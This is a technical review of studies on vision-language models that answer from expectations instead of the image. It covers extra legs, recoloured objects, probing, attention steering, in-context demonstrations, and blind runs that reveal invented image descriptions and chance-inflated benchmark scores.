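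The perception test is the weak point of this design. It checks whether the model can tell that the statue is in the picture, which the model can do without making out what the statue is holding. A model that recognises the statue but can't see the sword will pass this test and fail the last one, and the design will attribute its error to the language prior. A proper check would have to establish that the model can see the sword, or the fifth leg, which is still in dispute.

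### Separating sensitivity from bias

Signal detection theory can help test whether a model detects the added leg to some extent despite a strong expectation. Besides their counting questions, Vo and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" about both original and edited pictures. Their five main models were right about every original, but only 25.11% of the time about the edited pictures, where the right answer was "no".

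Vo and colleagues concluded that the models were too biased to recognise that the subject had changed. But models that couldn't tell the two kinds of picture apart at all would have said "yes" equally often to both, and these said "yes" to 100% of the originals and 74.9% of the edited pictures. Counting a "yes" to an original as a hit and a "yes" to an edited picture as a false alarm, and replacing the 100% with 99% because z(100%) is infinite, gives:

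d' = z(0.99) − z(0.749) = 2.326 − 0.671 ≈ 1.65

c = −[z(0.99) + z(0.749)] / 2 = −(2.326 + 0.671) / 2 ≈ −1.5

The models have some sensitivity to the difference between original and edited pictures, but they are strongly biased toward calling a picture normal. An observer with the same sensitivity and no such bias would correctly classify 80% of the originals and 80% of the edited pictures.

That readiness isn't excessive by everyday standards. A criterion of −1.5 is optimal for an observer with this sensitivity when ordinary pictures outnumber edited ones by about 12 to 1, since e^(1.5 × 1.65) ≈ 12. Outside a test, the ratio of four-legged to five-legged dogs is far higher. The low sensitivity is more surprising, because people can count the legs in these animal pictures almost perfectly after two seconds.

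This calculation is only an illustration. Replacing the 100% with 95% would give a d' of about 1.0, and 99.9% would give 2.4. The data also pool five models and seven kinds of picture. Models that noticed every edit in a quarter of the pictures and none in the rest would produce the same average, so the result doesn't show that any model is sensitive to extra legs. Models tend to say "yes" whatever the question. Asking "Is this an animal with 5 legs?" half the time would help separate that habit from an expectation about animals.

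Even a clean measurement would reflect the whole path from picture to answer, so a low d' could mean either that the encoder lost the information about the leg or that the language model failed to use it.

### Giving the model solved examples

A tester can also keep the picture the same and put solved examples, called demonstrations, before it in the prompt. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. Demonstrations can't improve the model's visual perception, so if they turn wrong answers into right ones, the model must already have had much of the necessary skill. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this test in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*.

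The researchers set five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming an animal's colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, saying which way an object faces, and saying where one object is relative to another. The main set had 650 ordinary pictures and 510 edited ones, such as a three-legged peacock and a diamond-shaped stop sign. Google's Gemini models generated or redrew the ordinary pictures too, so the edited ones couldn't be identified by traces of image generation. Two people labelled every picture without knowing the intended answer, and the researchers kept only 510 of the 936 edited candidates.

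Each demonstration consisted of a picture, a question and the right answer. Wang and colleagues gave the models up to 32 demonstrations, with a mix of ordinary and edited pictures. Each possible answer appeared about equally often, so a model couldn't score better just by repeating the most common one.

With 16 demonstrations, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27.2 percentage points on the edited pictures and 2.9 on the ordinary ones. The 32B version gained 15.1 points on the edited pictures and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. (The larger model's task-by-task results imply gains closer to 23 and 1, but the gap between edited and ordinary pictures remains.) If the demonstrations had only taught the models how to format an answer, scores should have risen on both kinds of picture.

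Ordinary pictures leave less room for improvement, which only partly explains why accuracy improved more on edited ones. On the colour task, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 70.0% to 96.7% on edited pictures but fell from 91.7% to 87.9% on ordinary ones.

Wang and colleagues describe the effect as a shift between ways of answering:

P(answer | picture, question, demonstrations) = sum over procedures of P(answer | picture, question, procedure) × P(procedure | picture, question, demonstrations)

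Suppose a model can either recall an animal's usual number of legs or count the legs in the picture. Recall is always right for ordinary animals and always wrong for edited ones, while counting is right 80% of the time for both (these numbers are invented). If the model counts 10% of the time, it scores 8% on edited animals and 98% on ordinary ones. If demonstrations get it to count half the time, it scores 40% and 90%. Accuracy on ordinary animals drops slightly because the model now sometimes miscounts animals it would have got right from memory. The measured leg-counting results followed this pattern. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 32.6 points on edited animals and lost 7.0 on ordinary ones, and the 235-billion-parameter model gained 29.4 and lost 6.3.

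The effect was much weaker in some other models. Wang and colleagues report overall gains of 9.7 to 30.3 points for five model families, but their results for the separate tasks don't support all of these figures. The third column below averages the task gains, weighted by the number of pictures:

| Model | Reported overall gain | Gain implied by the task results | Leg-counting accuracy, without and with 16 demonstrations |
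|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.5 | 11.1 | 42.0% → 76.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 9.7 | 10.0 | 33.0% → 53.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 30.3 | 19.6 | 30.0% → 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 15.5 | 2.3 | 30.0% → 31.0% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 18.3 | 3.2 | 30.0% → 30.6% |

InternVL3.5 gained no more than 6.2 points on any one task, so it can't have gained 18.3 points overall. The repeated 30.0% is also odd, because a model that always recalled the usual number would get all 90 ordinary animals right, which is 45% of the 200 pictures in this task. The models that scored 30.0% must have got at least 30 ordinary animals wrong, which recalling the usual number doesn't explain.

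### What the demonstrations change

Demonstrations that include edited animals also make a third leg more probable, so even weak visual evidence of one could then decide the answer. A gain in accuracy shows that the picture supplied usable evidence, but giving that evidence little weight may have been reasonable without the demonstrations.

In one control experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the questions and answers in the demonstrations but replaced the pictures with blanks. Qwen3-VL 32B's leg-counting accuracy was then 28.4%, compared with 32.1% without demonstrations and 54.4% with the full ones. Learning that the answers were spread evenly from one to five was evidently not enough to improve accuracy. Demonstrations of counting simple shapes instead of legs raised accuracy from 32.1% to 43.5%, about half of the full gain. The model couldn't learn from shapes whether the animals in this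 test were unusual, so this is the best evidence that demonstrations made it more likely to count.

The results on direction are harder to interpret. The 235-billion-parameter model made its largest gain on edited pictures in this task, 39.8 points, but the right answer was "up" or "down" for every edited picture and for none of the ordinary ones. Demonstrations that made the model more likely to answer "up" or "down" would raise its score on the edited pictures even if they didn't help it see those pictures any better.

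Demonstrations helped less where counting skill was weak. The gains were smaller for edited animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. Wang and colleagues also tested counting on 450 pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, where expectations about animals could not interfere. Demonstrations raised accuracy for some numbers and lowered it for others, including 10 and 15.

They argue that if errors persist despite demonstrations, the model probably lacks the skill. But in their own results, Qwen3.5 4B counted circles correctly in 95.0% of simple pictures without demonstrations and in 23.3% with 16 of them. The model could plainly count circles, and the demonstrations made it less accurate, perhaps because so many pictures make a very long prompt. An improvement with demonstrations is therefore much more informative than no improvement.

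### An earlier test that seemed to find no benefit

Vo and colleagues had already tried demonstrations on their animal pictures. They report in the main text that these don't help, but their detailed results are more mixed. They gave two models one example of a four-legged animal and one of a five-legged animal, each with its number of legs. In a second version, they added that someone had verified the number, and in a third they also hinted that the animal in question had an unusual number of legs.

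| Prompt | o4-mini: right | o4-mini: usual number | GPT-4.1: right | GPT-4.1: usual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.2% | 97.3% | 9.5% | 79.7% |
| Two examples | 1.8% | 80.5% | 25.3% | 70.7% |
| Two "verified" examples | 2.6% | 77.9% | 23.8% | 72.5% |
| Two "verified" examples and a hint | 8.3% | 13.0% | 60.8% | 30.4% |

Two examples raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by nearly 16 points, so the claim that examples don't help holds only for o4-mini. Some of o4-mini's replies included doubts about whether the examples were labeled correctly.

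Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result to too few demonstrations and too little variety in the answers, which may partly explain it. Two examples with the answers "four" and "five" do little to show that the task is about counting in general, and the models Wang and colleagues tested improved as the number of demonstrations grew. But they didn't test o4-mini, and 16 balanced demonstrations barely changed leg counting in InternVL3.5 or Qwen2.5-VL. The choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the design of the prompt.

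The results with the hint suggest that o4-mini had a different problem. It gave the usual number only 13% of the time, but 79% of its answers were some other wrong number. The model mostly stopped giving the usual number but still couldn't count the legs, as expected if its vision is weak. GPT-4.1 seems more likely to have seen the legs, although its score with the hint is hard to trust. A model told that a dog has an unusual number of legs, just after an example with five, could easily guess "five" without counting.

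### Reading the number of legs from internal activity

Researchers can also look for information about the extra leg in the model's internal activity. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on this activity. Without changing the model, they run many pictures through it, record the vectors at one stage, and fit a weighted sum of the numbers in each vector that separates, for example, five-legged animals from four-legged ones. If the probe then sorts new pictures correctly, the vectors must contain something that distinguishes the two groups.

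Vo and colleagues probed a small version of LLaVA-OneVision, whose language model has 0.5 billion parameters. They generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs and kept 696 for the final test. For comparison, they made a set of the same size showing four or five rectangles.

| Where the number was read | Animals | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the vision encoder | 95.3% | 99.4% |
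| Output of the projector | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Last layer of the language model | 89.1% | 100% |
| The model's own answers | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals, although the probe could usually tell them apart from four-legged ones, even at the last layer. Vo and colleagues concluded that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides this evidence with memorised knowledge.

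The results for rectangles weaken that conclusion. Pictures have no usual number of rectangles, yet the model answered correctly only 65.5% of the time, while the probe was always right. Accuracy fell between the last layer and the answer by 34 points for rectangles and 39 for animals. The drop for animals couldn't have been much larger, since a model that always says "four" gets half of them right. Still, this small model was clearly bad at reporting the number it had encoded, even with no expectation to mislead it.

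The probe, trained on more than 5,000 pictures, may also have learned to detect traces of editing instead of the fifth leg. Testing it on pictures of animals with an edited ear or tail would show whether it had.

Even a perfect probe wouldn't prove that the model can use what the probe finds. Suppose a vector contains just two numbers: a "dog" signal of 3, and a leg signal that is +1 for five legs and −1 for four. Suppose also that the model works out its preference for "four" over "five" like this:

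preference for "four" = 2 × dog signal − 0.5 × leg signal

The model's preference for "four" is 5.5 for the five-legged dog and 6.5 for the four-legged dog, so it answers "four" both times. A probe that reads only the leg signal is right both times, but it learned its weights from thousands of labelled pictures, training the model never had. The probe can't show whether the model is better described as overriding the leg signal with its knowledge of dogs or as never having learned to read that signal as a number. To find out, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and see what happens to its answer.

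### Changing what the model attends to

They can change attention, for example. Each attention head divides its attention among the earlier tokens, and a token's share determines how much information the head takes from it. Alzahrani and colleagues measured how much attention the last token before the answer gave to the image tokens covering the parts to be counted, such as a rabbit's extra ears. For edited pictures, these image tokens received 35.2% more attention when Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly than when it didn't. The difference was 19.6% in Gemma-3-4B.

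Attention may not be the cause here, since large, distinct ears might both attract attention and be easy to count. Alzahrani and colleagues therefore increased the attention directly. An attention head gives each token a score, converts the scores to weights, and normalizes the weights into shares. Adding log α to a token's score multiplies its weight by α. If the ears have 10% of the attention and α is 2, their share rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%. The researchers tried α values of 2 and 3 on the heads that best picked out the marked region. In half of the settings, they also blocked the rest of the image for those heads.

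Accuracy on edited pictures rose by an average of 3.3 points across 14 open models, and the prior-following rate fell by 4.0 points. The accuracy gain is small next to the 42-point drop from ordinary to edited pictures. It is also an upper limit for the settings tested, because each model's reported result is the best of 12. Human annotators had also marked where the relevant parts were, which nobody does for a model in ordinary use. Either too little attention to the counted parts is only a minor cause of the errors, or this is a crude way of correcting it.

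Wang and colleagues got larger effects by taking information away. They used a method that translates image tokens into approximate words, so that some tokens in the peacock picture came out as "peacock" and others as "leg". With 16 demonstrations in the prompt, four models paid less attention to the "peacock" kind of token and more to the "leg" kind. The researchers then removed the demonstrations and blocked the "peacock" kind of token while the model answered. These are the accuracies for leg counting, on ordinary and edited animals together:

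| Model | Nothing blocked | Random tokens blocked | Tokens naming the animal blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 32.1% | 28.2% | 46.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 40.9% | 36.5% | 58.8% |

Blocking tokens adds no information about legs, so the extra right answers must come from evidence that the model already had. This is better evidence than a probe can give that a model saw something and didn't use it, because the models themselves produced the answers. But without the "peacock" tokens, a model also has less reason to expect two legs, so, as with the demonstrations, the result doesn't show that the model had given its expectation too much weight.

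### A conflict that the picture usually wins

Colour is a useful comparison because models can usually see it well. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured photographs of familiar objects to make, for example, a blue strawberry. They asked three models with about seven billion parameters each either "What color is this strawberry?" or "What color are most strawberries?" The right answer to the second question is still "red".

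| Model | "This", ordinary picture | "This", recoloured | "Most", ordinary picture | "Most", recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

Recolouring hardly affected the models' accuracy on questions about "this" strawberry. When asked about most strawberries, they made mistakes, often by giving the colour in the picture. So models don't always follow a strong expectation about an object over what the picture shows. The results probably differ from those for legs because colour covers most of the object and is easy to read, while an extra leg takes up a small part of the picture.

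The researchers used early decoding to track this conflict through the models' layers. A language model normally converts its internal vector into word probabilities only after the last layer, and early decoding applies the same conversion after each earlier layer. When LLaVA-NeXT was asked the "most" question about a recoloured picture, the usual colour gained probability in the middle to late layers, but the picture's colour often overtook it near the end. With the "this" question, the picture's colour was usually ahead by the middle layers. It seems that the model had both answers available and that the question affected which one prevailed.

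They then tried to control the outcome by activation steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the model's internal activity as it runs. For each recoloured picture, they recorded the activity at the last word of the prompt with both questions and averaged the differences:

steering vector = average of (activity with "this" − activity with "most")

Golovanevsky and colleagues computed one such vector per layer and added them over a range of layers. This changed 92.5% of colour predictions from the object's usual colour to the one in the picture. In a similar test, where the pictures reversed the usual relative sizes of two objects, the same method changed 74.6% of predictions.

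Because the vector is an average over hundreds of differently coloured objects, it can't contain the information that this particular strawberry is blue. That information must have come from the picture, in a form the rest of the model could use. So for colour, the steering result answers the objection to probes.

This result doesn't settle whether models that miscount legs fail to see them or see them and don't use what they see. The vector captures the difference between two questions, so adding it may do little more than change "most" to "this" in the question, and the models already answered the "this" question well. When a model says a five-legged dog has four legs, the question was usually already about the dog in the picture. In the closest test for legs, Wang and colleagues blocked the tokens naming the animal, and Qwen3-VL 32B still got more than half of those pictures wrong.

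## Does the prior come from language or from vision?

A "language prior" need not be learned from text or triggered by words, though the name suggests both. A model can learn that dogs have four legs from sentences or from photographs, and either the word "dog" in a question or the dog in a picture could trigger that expectation. The source does not determine the trigger, so a model trained on thousands of texts that give the number might still recall it only when it recognises a dog in a picture.

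What triggers the prior matters to users. If the word "dog" triggers it, they can avoid it by asking about "this animal". If the sight of the dog triggers it, rewording the question won't help, but cropping the picture might. Where the prior came from matters more to developers, who have to decide whether to change the texts or the pictures in their training data.

### Naming the subject

Models can give the usual answer even when the question doesn't name the subject. Vo and colleagues asked about "this animal" without naming the species, so their models must have identified it from the picture.

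Names can add to the effect, though. Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", in a strip above each picture and repeated the counting questions. Average accuracy fell from 17.1% to 12.6%, and the drop ranged from 2.7 points for GPT-4.1 to 6.6 for o4-mini. The three reasoning models lost more than the other two. An unrelated word in the same strip would have been a useful control, because any added text might distract a model.

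They also put the name in the question for two models, changing, for example, "the left shoe" to "the left Nike shoe". Accuracy fell by 7.1 points for o4-mini and 2.4 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Chess and xiangqi pieces accounted for more than half of the average loss. On those pictures, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 44% to 16%, and its prior-following rate rose from 54% to 84%. Naming the animals changed almost nothing, but the two models had been right about only 0.1% of them without the name, so their accuracy could hardly fall.

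Alzahrani and colleagues made the opposite change. Their questions normally name the subject, so they replaced words like "parrot" with "animal" and names of vehicles and buildings with "object". Averaged over 16 models, accuracy and the prior-following rate hardly changed. Since these models got about half of the edited pictures right, their scores could have risen or fallen.

The two results may differ because Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off, while o4-mini reasons before it answers. That model counted chess pieces fairly well until the question named the subject. A name may reduce accuracy most when it leads a model to recall a number it would otherwise have counted. This is only a guess, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 also lost 6.6 points on the chess and xiangqi pieces even though it was not reasoning.

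Replacing the subject's name also leaves other words in the question that hint at the answer. "How many trunks does this animal have?" suggests one, and "How many sleeves does this object have?" suggests two. For pictures of people and hands, the replacement word was "human", which still indicates how many fingers to expect. The lack of change therefore shows that the subject's name adds little to the picture and the rest of the question, but it doesn't rule out an effect from the remaining words.

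Both papers use these tests of what triggers the prior to infer where it came from. Written names make models perform worse, which Vo and colleagues take as confirmation that the bias comes from text. But a written name could just as well trigger something the model learned from captioned photographs. Alzahrani and colleagues conclude from the test with generic nouns that the knowledge must come from the vision side, but a model could recognise a parrot in an image and then retrieve a fact it learned from text.

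Naming the object in the question also doesn't force a model to answer from expectation. The models Golovanevsky and colleagues tested usually gave the colour in the picture when asked about "this strawberry". *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) similarly reports that accuracy was at most 7.3 points lower for recoloured pictures than for ordinary ones.

### When a sentence predicts the wrong word

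The best evidence that words trigger the prior comes from a test in which the text makes a wrong answer likely. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 2,839 pictures, each with a caption that was missing a word. In one caption, the missing word is the game some women are playing on the beach. The picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball, but the sentence alone suggests "volleyball".

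The researchers first had each model complete the caption without the picture. They then scored how strongly the text favoured the model's own guess over the right word:

linguistic prior score = P(guess | text) / [P(guess | text) + P(right word | text)]

If a model given only the text assigns "volleyball" a probability of 0.594 and "soccer" 0.006, the score is 0.594 / (0.594 + 0.006) = 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the wrong word.

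To check whether a model had understood the picture, they asked whether soccer was being played, whether the women were playing soccer and the men volleyball, and whether it was the other way round. These are the final results for captions where a model answered all such questions correctly:

| Model | Right, score below 0.99 | Right, score 0.99 or more | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 57 of 58 (98.3%) | 129 of 135 (95.6%) | −2.7 |
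| Gemma 3 12B | 174 of 185 (94.1%) | 692 of 750 (92.3%) | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 66 of 69 (95.7%) | 134 of 146 (91.8%) | −3.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B | 42 of 43 (97.7%) | 89 of 99 (89.9%) | −7.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 50 of 54 (92.6%) | 105 of 116 (90.5%) | −2.1 |

Accuracy is lower in the high-scoring group for every model, but none of the five differences is large enough on its own to rule out chance. The formula may also favour the low-scoring group. When the text alone leads to the right word, the guess and the right word are the same, so the score is exactly 0.5. Any such captions left in the comparison would be easy, and all would fall in the low-scoring group.

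The high accuracy in the right-hand group is more striking than the differences. Even when the text favoured one word by at least 99 to 1, models that had passed the perception questions completed 90 to 96% of the captions correctly. Many of the errors that look like the work of words seem to involve misreading the picture as well. When four of the models stuck to a wrong guess despite the picture, they correctly rejected the false descriptions, such as the women playing volleyball, in only 16 to 30% of cases. When the picture led them to correct their guess, they did so in 53 to 61%. (The right answer to these questions was always "no", so a habit of saying "yes" would lower both figures.)

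Fang and colleagues then reworded captions without changing the picture. They had language models draft new wordings and kept those that lowered the prior score without changing which details of the picture the caption mentioned or how the model answered the perception questions. This gave them 100 pairs of captions per model. In one pair, a girl smells a mushroom that a woman is "holding up to her ___". Changing this to "holding in front of her ___" lowered the prior for "nose" from 0.998 to 0.148. The model's answer changed from "nose" to the correct word, "face", and since only the wording differed, it must have caused the change.

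However, some rewordings do more than weaken an expectation. One original caption describes a race car as red, [blank] and black, and the model filled in "Porsche". When the list of colours was moved to the end of the sentence, the model correctly answered "white", but the new word order also makes it clearer that the blank needs a colour. Fang and colleagues say the pairs show that such cases can occur but don't show how common they are, and that the prior may not be the only cause.

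This test also differs quite a bit from the five-legged dog example, because the model's expectation is about which word fits a sentence given in the prompt.

### Hiding what the subject is

If a model gives the usual answer because it recognises the dog, it should give that answer less often when the dog is harder to recognise. Alzahrani and colleagues kept the parts to be counted sharp and heavily blurred everything else, including the rest of the subject. Accuracy on edited pictures rose by an average of 4.3 points, and the prior-following rate fell by 4.8 points.

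That is about a tenth of the 42-point gap between ordinary and edited pictures. The blurring may understate the role of recognition because, as the researchers point out, a sharp leg or ear often reveals which animal it is. Stronger blurring would have made it unclear whether the parts belonged to one animal or several. But the blurring may also overstate that role, because keeping only the ears in focus shows the model where to look. Drawing a box around the ears without blurring anything would help separate the two effects.

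Vo and colleagues found a much larger effect when they removed what they call the background. Average accuracy rose from 17.1% to 38.1%, and the prior-following rate fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. But they also removed much of the subject, which left the models less to recognise. They cut the animals out of their surroundings and cropped the pictures to the legs, and they used code to strip down the flags and boards or make them look substantially different.

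Cropping also makes the task easier. It removes distractions and can devote more image tokens to each leg, which can correct an answer by itself, as with the five-legged wolf. The 21-point gain therefore reflects both weaker recognition and easier counting.

When the subject was hidden, the share of usual answers fell by 40.6 percentage points, but the share of right answers rose by only 21.1. The other 19.5 points went to different wrong answers, whose share rose from 7.3% to 26.7%. If the usual answer had been the only thing stopping the models from counting correctly, nearly all of the drop should have gone to right answers. Hiding the subject seems to stop many models from recalling the usual number without making them good at counting.

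The small LLaVA-OneVision model is an extreme example. When Vo and colleagues cropped its test pictures to the legs, the share of five-legged animals for which it answered "four" fell from 99% to 78%. But its accuracy on four- and five-legged animals together also fell, from 50% to 42%, even though a probe could still identify the number of legs from the vision encoder's output 96% of the time.

### Recognising an animal and naming it silently

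When a model sees a dog and answers "four", it may go straight from the dog's appearance to the number, or it may first identify the animal as a "dog" and then recall what it has read about dogs. Using a generic noun in the question doesn't prevent the second route, and even a perfect way to hide the subject wouldn't show which route the model took.

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, found signs that models name things internally. They applied early decoding to image tokens. For familiar shapes, the decoded words became more exact from layer to layer, for example from "triangle" to "pointed" to "star". Shapes made of random curves produced no such names.

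Models also matched shapes better when the shapes had names. In one task, they had to find the shape in a second picture that matched a shape in the first. Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 99.7% of the time for common shapes but only 57.1% of the time for random ones. The random shapes were harder to tell apart, but not enough to explain the whole gap, since comparing the model's internal vectors directly still gave the right match 86.1% of the time. Teaching models made-up names for unfamiliar shapes improved their matching. Training them directly on the matching task worked even better and made them rely less on names.

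Shahgir and colleagues didn't test whether naming the dog internally also makes the model recall the usual number of legs. If it does, the prior comes from both vision and language, because seeing the dog triggers the expectation and the model's knowledge of the word supplies the number.

### Expectations about how pictures look

Some expectations are hard to trace to text. Image generators, for example, tend to draw clocks showing ten past ten, though texts seldom mention what time a pictured clock shows. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026), 26 to 48% of the readable clocks from four generators showed that time, although the requested times varied. Advertisers have long photographed watches set to this time, and *It's Always 10:10* (2026) suggests that generators learned the tendency from such photographs.

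Models that answer questions about pictures seem to show similar biases. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested commercial models on the eye-chart letter E, which can face in different directions. The models read the ordinary, right-facing E accurately, and their errors on the other orientations mostly named one particular direction. For this reason, Wang and colleagues separate expectations tied to an object's identity, such as its number of legs or its colour, from expectations about common poses and layouts.

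A misleading expectation can also come from the test picture itself. Vo and colleagues' patterned grids have 6 to 12 cells on each side. The cells contain circles or tally marks, with one in each outermost cell and more towards the centre. One cell breaks the pattern, and the models have to say what it contains, for example by answering "How many circles are there in cell C3?" The five models gave the number that fit the pattern about twice as often as the right one.

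This result shows that models can give an expected answer even when there is no familiar subject to name. The expectation isn't a language prior, because no model could have learned the number for cell C3 in training. But some of these answers may come from reading the wrong cell. Each cell's number depends only on its distance to the nearest edge, so a neighbouring cell often contains the number that the pattern predicts for C3. Asking about unaltered cells whose neighbours contain different numbers would show how often models read the wrong cell.

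### An experiment to separate the accounts

A tester could compare the effects of an animal's name and its appearance by making them conflict. For example, the tester could show a picture of a dog edited to have six legs and ask "How many legs does this spider have?" The answer "eight" would follow the word, "four" the look of the animal, and "six" the legs in the picture. These numbers are far enough apart that miscounting by one leg wouldn't change the interpretation. The tester should also ask about "this dog" and "this animal", and pair the word "dog" with a six-legged spider. A wrong name is misleading text, so a model might answer "eight" to go along with the user. A model that objects to the word "spider" has clearly recognised the dog.

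Finding out where an expectation came from requires control over training. A researcher could invent a creature, call it a wug, and train two copies of the same open model:

- The first copy reads that wugs have three fins. It also sees pictures labelled "wug", but always with the fins out of view.
- The second copy sees many pictures of three-finned wugs and learns to answer "three" when asked about the fins. It never gets the name.

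Both copies then get a picture of a wug with four fins and the question "How many fins does this animal have?" In the first copy, only the name connects the creature's appearance to the number. If that copy answers "three" much more often than an untrained copy does, it has probably linked the picture to the name internally and used the number it learned from text. If the second copy also answers "three" much more often than an untrained copy, an expectation learned from pictures can influence the answer without a name.

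Both copies should also learn about a second creature whose number of fins varies from picture to picture, so that no number is usual. Accuracy on this creature measures how well each copy counts and how much blurring or cropping helps counting in general. For example, if cropping raises accuracy by 20 points for wugs and 15 for the other creature, only about 5 points come from hiding what the wug is. The main weakness of this design is that a few thousand training examples would probably create a much weaker expectation than models have about dogs.

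## What does it show when a model answers without the image?

The simplest way to find out whether a question depends on its picture is a blind run, in which the model gets the question and any answer options but no image. Goyal and colleagues' test of a question-only model was an early example. Blind runs take little effort and need no edited pictures, but it is easy to read too much into their results.

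### Filtering questions before a test

Test builders run models without the images to find and remove questions that can be answered from the text alone. MMStar (2024) kept 1,500 questions from existing tests after dropping those that text-only language models could often answer. MMMU-Pro (2024) filtered a collection of university-level questions in a similar way and offered up to ten answer options instead of four to make guessing harder.

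The answer options, like the question text, can give away the answer. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) tests models on each question in four forms: complete, without the question text, without the image, and with only the answer options. The last form identifies questions whose correct option stands out from the others.

Careful test design can make scores without images very low. Six open models got only 1.5 to 9.4% of Singla and colleagues' questions right without the images. In *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test covering many academic subjects, GPT-5-Mini did much worse without images but still answered 60 questions correctly. The researchers read those 60 questions and found that some had enough clues in the text to answer without the picture.

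### Descriptions of pictures nobody sent

A blind run can also show whether a model notices that the image is missing. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, with ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds and licence plates. Models received the questions with no image attached, and GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. Replies that did neither counted as mirages, meaning confident descriptions of images the model never received.

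GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants all produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Without an image, Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide that was also missing, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

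The mirage rates depended heavily on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", a kind of instruction common in model testing, most models produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time. Mirages were less common in the companies' chat products than through their APIs, but became about as common when the prompt included a false statement that it came with one attachment.

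The judge checked only whether a reply admitted the image was missing or expressed doubt, so a reply that used general knowledge and described no picture would also have counted as a mirage. The researchers reduced this risk by adding "Answer based on the image" to questions that made sense without an image. The examples leave little doubt that models often invented what they described.

In a separate test, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a description and final diagnosis of a skin mole, a heart tracing, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray or a pathology image. They repeated each request 200 times, always stating that an image was attached when none was. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

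It is reasonable for a model to lean somewhat towards disease without seeing the image, because people who ask for a diagnosis are more likely than average to be ill, and laboratories mostly examine tissue that a doctor already finds suspicious. That could justify guessing that the unseen mole is abnormal, but not describing it.

The rate at which models describe missing images varies even within medicine, and other prompts have produced much lower rates. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, from the CMU Robotics Institute, describes an analysis of about 11,700 replies from Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini to medical questions with no image attached. The models declined to answer in about 82% of cases and invented a diagnosis in the other 18%.

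### How much of the blind score is luck?

Asadi and colleagues also tested four models on six established benchmarks, with and without the images: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two generations of Gemini (2.5 Pro and 3 Pro). They divided one accuracy by the other:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy, averaged over the six benchmarks. The share kept on each benchmark, averaged over the models, ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

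These ratios include lucky guesses. All 430 questions in the test set of VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, have yes-or-no answers, so flipping a coin would score about 50%. Suppose a model scores 60% without images and 75% with them (these numbers are invented). Its mirage score is 80%, although it beats the coin by only 10 points without images and by 25 points with them. Subtracting chance from both accuracies gives a fairer ratio:

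chance-corrected ratio = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) applied this correction to a model with three billion parameters. Before the correction, the benchmarks BLINK and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse had similar ratios, 0.83 and 0.85. Afterwards, the ratios were 0.27 for BLINK and 0.66 for MathVerse. BLINK's two ratios imply that the model scored only about 1.3 times the chance rate even with the images, so guessing alone could match most of its score.

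The same correction can be applied to three benchmarks for which Asadi and colleagues published counts of blind answers. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of questions correctly without images (456 of 1,042) and 61.5% with them. The raw ratio is 43.8 / 61.5 = 71%. Asadi and colleagues describe the questions as having five options, so chance is 20% and the corrected ratio is (43.8 − 20) / (61.5 − 20) = 57%. They also describe MedXpertQA-MM, a test of medical expertise, as having five options, and their version of MMMU-Pro as having four.

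| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
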